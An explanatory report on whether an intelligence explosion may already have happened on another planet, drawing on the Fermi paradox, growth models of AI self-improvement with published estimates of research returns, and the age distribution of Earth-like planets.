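# Whether a technological singularity has already happened elsewhere in the universe

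## What does it mean to say that a singularity has already happened elsewhere?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines begin to improve machine intelligence, each gain speeds the next, and the process ends in an intelligence far above the human level. Most writers place it in humanity's future, but the definition doesn't require humans. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and many of its stars are older than the Sun. If another species built computers a million or a billion years before we did, it may already have had a singularity. Any claim that this has happened must be consistent with the fact that no one has found a sign of alien technology.

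### The terms

The mechanism goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design its own successor, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Later writers call its end state superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field.

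The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he quotes Good's passage and describes the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a break in human history that accelerating technology seemed to be bringing nearer, but Vinge thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil meant something closer to a period of very rapid technological change, which he dated to around 2045 by extrapolation.

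Vinge's emphasis on unpredictability is hard to apply to other planets, because nobody on Earth can check whether an alien forecaster's models broke down. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is easier to apply, so "singularity" in this report means an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, regardless of what happens to the species that started it.

The missing evidence is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009), a review of the debate, reduces the argument to two premises: there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System, and they have had more than enough time to get here. The estimates it collects suggest that a civilization could colonize the whole Galaxy in one million to one hundred million years, while the Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion.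 The low estimates assume self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on, so that their number grows exponentially. Ćirković adds that the puzzle would remain even if such probes were proved impossible, because we have not detected another civilization by any means.

Astronomers call an observable effect of technology a technosignature. It may be a radio signal, an artefact, or waste heat, which is the infrared radiation that any large use of energy must eventually give off. How far away a civilization would be visible depends largely on how much power it uses. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by their power use. A Type II civilization uses the power of a whole star, and a Type III uses that of a whole galaxy. A Type III civilization ought to be visible from other galaxies, but Ćirković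 notes that surveys of a huge volume of space had found none by 2009.

### What "already" means when light is slow

Light from a distant event takes time to arrive, so an event can have happened already and still be impossible to observe. Physicists call the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now our past light cone. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, build this into their statement of the Fermi paradox, which for them is the absence of extraterrestrials and their manifestations from our past light cone, and from nowhere else. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

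Suppose that an intelligence explosion took place *T* years ago at a distance of *D* light years. If we leave out the expansion of space, its light has reached us when *D* is no greater than *T*, and a telescope would then show the civilization as it was *T* − *D* years after the event. A probe moving at a fraction *v* of light speed has arrived only if *D*/*v* is no greater than *T*. At a tenth of light speed, for example, a journey of 50,000 light years takes half a million years.

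| Place of the explosion | Distance in light years | When it happened | What we could see today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Milky Way | 70,000 | 1 million years ago | The civilization 930,000 years after the event |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 1 million years ago | Nothing of it for another 1.5 million years |
| A remote galaxy | 3 billion | 2 billion years ago | Nothing of it for roughly another billion years |
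| The same remote galaxy | 3 billion | 5 billion years ago | The civilization roughly 2 billion years after the event |

The expansion of space changes the figures for the remote galaxy somewhat, but not which of the two events we could see. Over such distances, "ago" also needs a convention, because observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. Cosmologists use the time since the Big Bang, as measured by a clock that moves with the general expansion.

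An intelligence explosion two billion years ago in a galaxy more than two billion light-years away would be as real as any event in history, and older than the first animals on Earth. No telescope could show it to us now because its light has not reached us yet, so we can't tell by looking in that direction whether it happened.

We see distant galaxies as they were long ago, when anyone living in them had had less time to develop. In a paper first published in 2003, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick repeats Kardashev's remark that the most distant civilizations would be the youngest and least developed, and the nearest would be the oldest.

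### Where the idea came from

The idea that the universe is full of minds older and better than ours predates the computer. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocketry pioneer who died in 1935, supposes in *Creatures of higher levels of development than humans* (English text, 2024) that the level of a planet's inhabitants depends on how long life has been developing there. He considers the Earth young and argues that, because a planet's infancy is short compared with its whole life, only a few planets can be in it at any moment. Most must therefore have reached maturity, with inhabitants "perfect in body, senses, mind, knowledge and might". In *The Cosmic Philosophy*, a late work, he estimated the number of suns and their planets and concluded that a million billion billion worlds had life and intelligence at least equal to ours.

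Tsiolkovsky assumed that life appears wherever conditions are good and then advances steadily, which a modern sceptic would ask him to prove. He did see that the lack of any sign of extraterrestrials needed explaining. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, point out that his writings anticipated both Fermi's question and several answers that astronomers proposed in the 1970s. One of his answers was that older beings leave humanity alone so that it can develop in its own way.

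His perfect beings had bodies, but in 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway put machines in their place. In a book on intelligence in the universe, they argued that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being ruled by them. A more famous book by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan overshadowed theirs that same year. For decades, SETI continued to look for biological beings who used radio. Vinge touched on the subject in the afterword to a 1986 novel, where he compared a sudden disappearance of the human race with the lack of signals from the sky.

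The fullest early treatment is Dick (2003), *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, which proposes that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is no longer biological. Dick argues from three premises: extraterrestrial civilizations could be billions of years old; a technological civilization lasts more than a hundred years and probably much longer; and over long periods cultural evolution, which is far faster than biological evolution, produces something beyond biological intelligence. He bases the third on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", because societies that don't improve it fall behind those that do. From forecasts about AI on Earth, he concludes that any civilization that survives for a thousand years after entering the computer age will almost certainly have handed its thinking over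 to machines. He compares that thousand years with the billion or more that intelligence has had to develop, and estimates that only one technological civilization in a million is still biological.

This argument resembles Tsiolkovsky's about infancy, except that civilizations eventually become machines, and it has a similar weakness. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if civilizations last roughly a billion years after the change. If they die out after ten thousand, about one in ten would be biological at any moment. Dick acknowledges that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from a single planet. His conclusion is also weaker than the claim that a singularity has happened, because a slow handover to machines over many centuries, with no runaway process, would also produce a postbiological universe.

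### The argument as premises

Together, these ideas form a six-premise argument that a singularity has already happened within our reach, and that this is consistent with the sky we see.

1. Some habitable planets are old enough for a technological species, one that builds machines at least as capable as those of twentieth-century humans, to have appeared on them well before now.
2. On at least one such planet, a technological species did appear.
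3. Its machines went through an intelligence explosion that ended in superintelligence.
4. That civilization had a large head start, meaning that it reached our technical level long before we did.
5. It was near enough for its light or its machines to have reached us by now.
6. What followed was something that our searches so far would have missed.

The first three premises rely on the large number of planets. If each of *N* planets has the same small chance *p* of having produced an intelligence explosion by today, and the planets are independent of one another, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is close to 1 when *N* times *p* is well above 1. With Tsiolkovsky's 10^24 planets, an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have happened somewhere even if *p* were only one in 10^23. However, *p* is the product of several chances that nobody has measured, including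 the chance that life starts at all, and no known fact sets a minimum for *p*, whether one in 10^23 or any other figure.

The fourth and fifth premises belong together because the head start must cover both the light's travel time and the time the civilization needed to get from our level to superintelligence. A head start of a million years is ample within the Milky Way, where no star is much more than 100,000 light years away, unless that transition was very slow, but it is far too short for a galaxy three billion light years away.

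The third premise is in tension with the sixth, because the more a superintelligence can do, the stranger it is that we see nothing it has done. One possible explanation is that the visible stage is brief. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology leaves only a narrow window in which instruments like ours could detect a civilization. Another is that the evidence is nearby and nobody has looked properly. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) sets out the Fermi argument as a chain of inferences from "they exist" through "they are here" to "we observe them", and argues that the last step is weak. Messenger probes could be sitting unnoticed in the asteroid belt or at the Lagrange points, where the gravity of two bodies lets a small object hold its position relative to them. Unless we can say how likely we would be to have seen such probes, we cannot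 conclude from not seeing them that they are absent.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that a singularity "has probably happened out there" may mean that it happened somewhere, or that it happened where its effects could have reached us. A separate claim, often unstated, is that we would have noticed if it had. These three claims need different premises, and our not having detected any alien technology affects the plausibility of each differently.

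| Claim | Premises it needs | What the silence does to it |
|---|---|---|
| It happened somewhere | 1, 2 and 3; any head start will do, so long as the event lies before today | Nothing directly, if it happened outside our past light cone |
| It happened within our past light cone | 1 to 5 | Counts against it, in so far as we would have noticed |
| If it happened there, we would have noticed | None of 1 to 5; it is the denial of 6 | Cannot settle it alone, since the silence fits both an empty sky and a poor search |

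The last two claims, that a singularity took place within our past light cone and that we would have noticed it, cannot both be true, because we have not noticed one. The writers who have addressed the question most directly disagree about which claim to reject.

In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, Kurzweil (2008) argues that we are probably the first technological civilization in our "light sphere", the region open to us by electromagnetic communication, which would mean that no singularity has happened elsewhere in it. He rejects what he calls the common wisdom of SETI, that this region must contain millions of technological civilizations. Because technology accelerates, he reckons that a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from its first radio to engineering on a scale that nobody could overlook. If there were millions of civilizations of all ages, nearly all of them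 would have passed that stage long ago, and we would see their works throughout the sky, but we don't. His argument assumes that superintelligences build large, visible things, and it does not extend past the light sphere.

*Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (Gale, Wandel and Hill, 2019), a letter to an astrobiology journal, starts from estimates that computers could overtake the human brain within decades. It suggests that older civilizations may have gone through their own singularity long ago and may now communicate in ways that we cannot detect. That would explain why radio telescopes have detected no signals. It does not answer Kurzweil's point about engineering, because a civilization that communicates undetectably would still give off waste heat if it used a star's worth of power. The suggestion therefore also requires that the machines use little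 energy or that we have not searched well enough for their waste heat.

A simulation study, *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion. Artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way in most of its runs and the universe in virtually all of them. The paper suggests that we see no evidence of these intelligences because they are not interested in us, though it calls this discussion speculative at best. Indifference would explain why they haven't contacted us, but hardly why we haven't detected their waste heat. Every civilization would also have to be indifferent, since a single exception would break the silence. Ćirković holds that a good solution to the Fermi paradox should rest on few independent causes, and he advises against solutions that require every civilization to share a habit, each for its own reasons.

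That objection is weaker against someone who claims only that a singularity happened once within our reach. They have to explain only why that one was quiet, and can attribute the absence of all the others to rarity. But the rarer singularities are, the less likely it is that even one happened inside our past light cone.

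## What would an earlier civilization have needed for an intelligence explosion?

How rare singularities are depends on what they require. A species must first have computers, which take refined metals, electricity and industry, so its planet and culture matter. Its AI research must then produce gains large enough that each one brings the next sooner. Whether it does depends on the size of one exponent, which measures how strongly existing progress speeds up further progress.

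### A planet where things burn

People on Earth got their metals with fire. Copper melts at 1083 °C and iron at 1535 °C, and from the first metalworkers to the early industrial era, people reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal in air. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) sets the threshold for open-air fire at 18% oxygen, compared with the 21% in Earth's air. In the experiments it cites, paper does not burn in air with less than about 16% oxygen, seldom catches fire below 18.5%, and lights reliably only above 20%.

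Animals can live with less oxygen than fire needs. Balbi and Frank give 2% as the minimum for a simple circulatory system and roughly 12% for a body the size of the smallest mammals. A planet could therefore have intelligent animals but too little oxygen for fire. Earth may have had too little for some tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. If so, a tool-using species alive then could not have cast metal.

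Part of this argument holds on any planet. Copper has the same melting point everywhere, and chemistry leaves few substitutes for oxygen because fluorine and chlorine, though more energetic, are too reactive to build up in an atmosphere. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021) also treats oxygen as the only strong oxidant stable enough to accumulate, but leaves open whether the carbon dioxide limits of Earth's animals apply to life elsewhere. The claim that metalworking needs fire, rather than just heat, rests on Earth's history. Balbi and Frank mention focused starlight, geothermal heat and natural nuclear reactions as alternatives, but prefer burning plants because fuel is easy to find, carry and light. That is a good reason to expect most species to start with fire, but it doesn't show that all of them must.

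They also think that artificial or postbiological life would still need oxygen for large-scale industry. This is less convincing, because a society with electric furnaces can melt metal without burning anything. Oxygen seems more necessary for starting industry than for sustaining it.

The oxygen argument also favors dry land, because fire does not burn under water. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* cites work by Manasvi Lingam and Avi Loeb, who think technological civilizations are unlikely in aquatic environments. According to the same paper, ice-covered planets outnumber Earth-like ones by a thousand to one, so if Lingam and Loeb are right, most of the places where life might exist would be unlikely to produce a computer. Balbi and Frank allow that an aquatic species might become intelligent, communicate and use tools, but it would lack the concentrated energy of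 combustion.

A planet with enough oxygen for fire probably has fuel too. Photosynthesis makes both, and oxygen builds up only when sediment buries dead plant matter before it can react with the air. On Earth, a small part of that buried carbon became coal and oil. Another planet's geology would determine whether its carbon lay in seams that miners could reach.

Physics constrains culture less than the other requirements, because no physical law makes a species take up farming, live in dense settlements or invent writing. Balbi and Frank cite evidence that dates the first controlled use of fire to as early as 1.5 million years ago, and copper tools and weapons to the sixth millennium BCE. If the early date is right, our ancestors had fire for well over a million years without smelting anything. The chemistry was the same throughout, so the delay must have had other causes. Farming, dense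 settlement and, later, writing are the usual explanations for what ended the delay, because they let each generation build on what the last one knew.

AI progress on Earth has also relied heavily on text from the internet and on demonstrations by human experts, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A species with computers but no comparable store of records would have had to train its machines some other way. Newer methods, in which a program learns from whether its attempts succeed, suggest that this might have been possible in mathematics and programming, where answers are quick to check.

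### When growth runs away

Suppose that a species has built machines able to do the research that improves them. Let *A* be their capability, and let the speed of progress depend on *A* alone:

*dA*/*dt* = *c* · *A*^*s*

Here *c* is a constant. Better machines do more research, which raises the exponent *s*, but they have also used up the easier discoveries, which lowers it. Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, *dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once machines do all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, so *s* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. This exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort. When the total research done so far doubles, *A*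 doubles *r* times.

If *g* is the growth rate at the start and *A*₀ the starting capability, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ · [1 − (*s* − 1)*gt*]^(−1/(*s* − 1))

For *s* above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(*g*(*s* − 1)), and *A* goes to infinity. If *g* is 0.5 per year, a rate that would raise capability by about 65% in the first year if it held constant, *A* reaches infinity after 10 years at *s* = 1.2 and after 4 years at *s* = 1.5. For *s* below 1, the bracket grows and *A* keeps rising, but its growth rate keeps falling.

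| *s* | Growth rate after 3 years | Capability after 3 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.38 a year | 3.7 times the start | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 0.50 a year | 4.5 times the start | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.71 a year | 5.9 times the start | Infinite after 10 years |
| 1.5 | 2.0 a year | 16 times the start | Infinite after 4 years |

After three years, the civilization that will fizzle out (*s* = 0.8) and the one that will run away (*s* = 1.2) differ by a factor of only 1.6, which crude measurements could easily miss. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use. When this number exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle of development. A system can pass that point before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very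 fast without passing it. Fast progress on Earth is therefore weak evidence of a runaway.

### What bends the curve

No machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues give two reasons: some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and hardware can only run so fast. They expect *r* to drop below 1 eventually. A singularity still happens if the machines become superintelligent before then.

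Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. In each cycle, a generation of machines must design, train, test and deploy its successor. Training runs on Earth can take three months or more. If every cycle took at least three months, there would be at most four a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Ord shows that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the cycle time itself rapidly approaches zero, which makes such growth harder to achieve than economic models suggest. He also describes a neglected class of growth curves that are faster than exponential but never become infinite. A civilization on one of these curves could still go from our level to superintelligence quickly.

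Tasks that machines cannot do also limit an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, and separates the share of tasks AI can perform from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power. With the paper's value for how well one task can substitute for another, automating half of the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited machine labour, because people still have to do the other half. Automating 90% raises the limit to roughly 370-fold. Automation alone is not enough either, because a fixed stock of computers has to spread its work over more and more tasks. In this model, an explosion requires AI both to perform a larger share of tasks and to do more work per unit of computing power, and the slower of these two improvements limits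 its speed.

Researchers also have to test their ideas on real computers. If the necessary experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data Chan and colleagues cite suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow this way. Some algorithms may also work well only at a scale that a civilization's computers haven't reached, in which case progress would require more chips and the power to run them.

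Software efficiency also has a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) guesses that a software explosion starting from GPT-6, then a future model, could raise efficiency 100,000-fold, though diminishing returns might end it sooner. If *A* in the growth equation measures efficiency, then at *s* = 1.5 the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value once *A* has risen 100-fold. At *s* = 1.2, *A* has to rise 100,000-fold first, so growth would become ten times faster only as the software reached its limit.

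An older civilization could have built more hardware, which would have given it an advantage over a loop of software improvements confined to existing machines. Each round of hardware expansion would be slow because factories and power stations take years to build, but a head start of a million years leaves time for a great many rounds.

### What research on Earth shows so far

Humans are the only species known to have tried this, and they have not finished. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the AI company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used programs that could write and edit entire files. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, report that the AI share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that AI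 carried out 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

The companies compiled these figures themselves. The figures measure code, tasks and money, all of which can rise quickly while discoveries come only a little faster. Chan and colleagues add that success on AI benchmarks does not always carry over to real work, and that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

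Judging whether an intelligence explosion has begun requires knowing how much improved machines speed up the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates this by multiplying three numbers: the algorithmic progress that research effort produces, the research effort that more capable AI adds, and the capability that better algorithms bring. If the product exceeds 1, acceleration sustains itself even without more people or computers. The paper puts the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The third is 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means that each additional point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

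Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Over the same period the company's best public model gained 16 points, which works out to a 9% productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times from a survey of technical workers, which would give only 2 to 4% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

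But the 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation group METR, two of the authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

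Other researchers ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, in which the answer depends on whether *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, use estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. The averages, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, give *s* = 1.39. If that held and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

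These values may be too high because they come from years in which computing power grew enormously, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. On the other hand, most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, and including them would raise the value.

Tadepalli doesn't assume full automation. He calculates separate returns for the two kinds of progress in his model, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. He gets 3.45 for the growing share of automated tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, which is probably too high because the model leaves out the limits on computing for training and experiments. Ord, who is more doubtful, says in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence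 explosion.

### From one planet to a general rule

Some of what people learn about AI on Earth should hold anywhere. The limits on how efficient an algorithm can be are mathematical, so alien programmers would face the same ones, and their ideas might get harder to find at a similar rate. But the effect of adding researchers, the amount of computing a society can afford and the tasks it leaves to living beings all depend on the society. A society could also satisfy the equation and still decide not to go ahead. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

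A more basic difficulty is that every measured value of *r* comes from research led by humans, with machines at most partly in charge. A singularity depends on the values beyond the human level, and nobody has measured whether *r* stays above 1 there. An explosion on Earth next year would prove that one is possible for a species like ours, but we would still know little about how many others get that far.

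Even if AI never caused an intelligence explosion on Earth, an earlier civilization might still have had one. Better AI can raise economic output, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops can push a system over the threshold when the software loop is too weak to do it alone. Even if *s* stayed below 1, an old civilization could have made its AI far more capable. At *s* = 0.5 and the same starting rate of 0.5 a year, capability would be about 63,000 times higher after a thousand years if nothing else stopped it. The civilization's machines might well become superintelligent, but they would do so gradually, without an explosion and therefore without a singularity.

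### Would others build thinking machines at all?

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, but not of electronic computers, and that human brains may already be near the limit. On this view, human-level biological intelligence would be a brief phase, which for us may end within a century or two, followed by machines that might last for billions of years.

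Brains plausibly have a physical limit that machines could exceed, but it doesn't follow that every species would build such machines. Dick argues that competition between societies would push them to. A species with a single government, or one whose members rarely compete, would not face that pressure.

Time is a better argument for convergence. If a technological species has a one in a hundred chance of building self-improving machines in any given century, about 37% of surviving species would still be without them after 10,000 years, and fewer than one in 10,000 after 100,000 years. To remain without them, a species would have to refrain from building them in every century. But this argument assumes that the chance is constant across species and centuries. An ocean species without metals has no chance while it stays in the water, and a society that has learned to enforce a ban may get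 better at it with practice.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* assumes, rather than derives, a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 that an intelligent species produces an AI that can communicate across space. The paper treats the step to AI as a second filter, just as hard to pass as the step from intelligence to interstellar communication. In the main scenario, the longer life of machines roughly makes up for the extra filter, so the typical numbers of detectable biological and artificial civilizations in the Milky Way are about equal.

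The paper's finding that AI dominates depends a good deal on how it classifies the Galaxy. It counts the Galaxy as dominated by AI whenever a run contains at least one detectable AI civilization, however many biological ones there are, because it assumes machines spread faster. In a scenario where both kinds last equally long, biological civilizations are about a hundred times more numerous, yet AI still dominates in 48% of the runs and biology in 29%. Readers who doubt that assumption about machines have little reason to accept these percentages.

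In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton also believes that intelligent life can build such machines fairly easily. Rees and Livio think the machines may be common but have no urge to expand. Walton expects them to spread, and since we see none, he thinks the most likely explanation is that humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. He suggests that others may never have started because Earth is an unusual planet, and cites evidence that includes Robert Stern and Taras Gerya's work on the importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics for complex life.

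## Was there time for an earlier technological species, and how likely was one?

Walton's idea that humanity came first in the Galaxy looks doubtful if one considers only the time available. More than nine billion of the universe's 13.8 billion years passed before the Earth formed. The time available to a species elsewhere depends on when rocky planets began to form, and nobody has measured the odds that a technological species arose in that time.

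### The ages of Earth-like planets

The Big Bang made hydrogen and helium but not the heavier elements in rock, such as oxygen, silicon and iron. Stars make these elements by fusion and release them through winds and explosions. Later stars then form from the enriched gas. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, and they call a star's share of metals its metallicity. The earliest stars had almost no metals, so rocky planets could not have formed around them.

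Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, estimated how long this delayed the first Earths. He assumed that stars with less than about a tenth of the Sun's metallicity have no Earth-like planets, and that above this level the chance of having one rises in proportion to metallicity. Too much metal is also harmful in his model, because metal-rich stars often have hot Jupiters, giant planets that would have destroyed any young Earth as they migrated close to their star. To estimate this danger, he compared 32 stars known to host hot Jupiters with ordinary Sun-like stars nearby. He then combined both effects with the history of star formation and the gradual build-up of metals.

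In the resulting distribution, Earth-like planets start forming about 1.5 billion years after the first stars. Their average age today is 6.4 billion years, 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years more than the Earth's. About three quarters of them are older than the Earth.

In *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, Behroozi and Peeples (2015) used planet counts from the Kepler space telescope. They reconstructed how galaxies of different masses formed their stars over time, and assumed 15 Earth-like planets per thousand new stars, regardless of metallicity. In their model, the Earth formed after about 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist today. The Milky Way has roughly a billion such planets, though this figure could be wrong by a factor of up to ten. Their definition of "Earth-like" includes Venus and Mars.

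*Terrestrial planets across space and time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016) also includes the planets of M dwarfs, the small, dim stars that greatly outnumber Sun-like ones. It gives rocky planets an average age of 7.3 billion years around Sun-like stars and 8.4 billion around M dwarfs, each uncertain by about a billion. M dwarfs have about 98% of the rocky planets in this count. However, their flares and radiation may strip away a planet's atmosphere, so it is safer to base an argument about earlier technological species on the planets of Sun-like stars.

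These three calculations treat metals differently, but in all of them most Earth-like planets are older than ours. The exact metal requirement matters little because most stars formed after their galaxies had built up enough metal. Behroozi and Peeples found that a strict minimum metallicity would remove less than 10% of Earth-like planets. It would remove many of those around stars more than 12 billion years old, so the earliest habitable planets remain in doubt. The oldest star then known to have rocky planets was about 11.2 billion years old, so it formed more than six billion years before the Earth.

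The planets would look much younger through a telescope, since we see distant ones as they were long ago. Zackrisson and colleagues put the average age of the rocky planets on our past light cone at only 1.7 billion years. Light that has travelled for more than about 9.3 billion years left its source when the universe was younger than the Earth is now, so no planet that far away can appear as old as ours. Of the planets that do appear older, 90% are close enough that their light took about seven billion years or less to reach us. If a singularity is most likely on an old planet, the distant universe adds fewer visible candidates than its total number of planets suggests.

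Behroozi and Peeples point out that the 80% figure depends on how quickly the species doing the counting evolved, so it doesn't show that humanity is a latecomer. A species that took 50 billion years to evolve would find that many planets had formed in the meantime, and would think its own had formed early. Humans evolved in less time than the Milky Way would need to double its number of stars, so most existing planets were bound to be older than ours. If one also counts the planets that will form in the future, the Earth came before at least 92% of them.

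From this early position, they calculate at most an 8% chance that the universe will only ever have one civilization. The calculation assumes that Earth's civilization is the first, so all the others it predicts are in the future, and it provides no evidence for an earlier one.

### A head start of two billion years

If a planet formed 6.5 billion years ago, two billion years before the Earth, and life on it developed at the Earth's pace, its inhabitants would have built their first computers two billion years ago. That was a few hundred million years after traces of oxygen began to persist in the Earth's air. Even if they then took a million years to get from computers to superintelligence, that would be one two-thousandth of their head start. Light from their civilization would have reached us by now if their galaxy were within roughly two billion light years.

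The head start equals the planet's age minus the time its species took to develop, so the example is sensitive to the assumed pace.

| Time from the planet's formation to its first computers | Head start on a planet 6.5 billion years old |
|---|---|
| 3 billion years | 3.5 billion years |
| 4.5 billion years, as on Earth | 2 billion years |
| 6 billion years | 0.5 billion years |
| 7 billion years | None; they will reach our level in 0.5 billion years |

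A planet's star also limits how long a species has to develop. The Sun is slowly brightening, and climate models suggest that land plants on Earth will die out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. An exact twin of the Earth that was 6.5 billion years old would therefore already have lost its land plants. A species that developed there at our pace would have had more than a billion years to leave, or to hand over to machines that need no plants. A species that needed 7 billion years would never have appeared, unless its star was somewhat smaller than the Sun and stayed stable for longer.

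Even on a planet exactly as old as the Earth, development that was 1% faster would give a species a head start of 45 million years. If technological species have appeared at a steady rate over the last five billion years, only one in 5,000 appeared within the last million years, so any species that came before us probably came long before us.

The existence of an earlier technological species is much harder to establish. Ćirković cites a later version of Lineweaver's calculation, in which the average Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.9 billion years older than ours. He argues that, on ordinary assumptions, millions of planets in the Galaxy should then have civilizations a billion years old. Since we observe none, he concludes that at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. It may be the assumption that life and intelligence usually appear given enough time.

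An earlier technological species may be improbable even if there was enough time for one. If the chance that a habitable planet ever produces a technological species is one in 10^30, a universe with 10^21 such planets will almost certainly never have one, however old the planets are.

### How small the odds would have to be

Nobody can estimate that chance from first principles, but it is possible to calculate how small it must be for us to be alone. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, did this by asking how many technological species have ever existed, including those that died out long ago. If *H* is the number of planets in habitable zones, where liquid water could exist on the surface, and *b* is the chance that such a planet ever produces a technological species, the expected number of species is

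*A* = *H* · *b*

Observations of planets around other stars have constrained *H* fairly well. Frank and Sullivan assume one habitable-zone planet for every five stars, which gives 6 × 10^10 in the Milky Way and 4 × 10^21 in the observable universe. The expected number of species is 1 when *b* equals 1/*H*. That value of *b* is 1.7 × 10^−11 for the Milky Way, or about one in 60 billion, and 2.5 × 10^−22 for the observable universe.

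The paper's best-known threshold is a hundred times lower, 2.5 × 10^−24. At that value, a technological species would appear in only one of a hundred runs of the universe's history. Frank and Sullivan conclude that humanity is not the only technological species ever if the true odds are higher than this, which is too strong. With odds only slightly above the threshold, the expected number of other species would still be about 0.01, and we would almost certainly be alone. The values for *A* = 1 are better break-even points, although at those values the chance of at least one other species is still only 63%.

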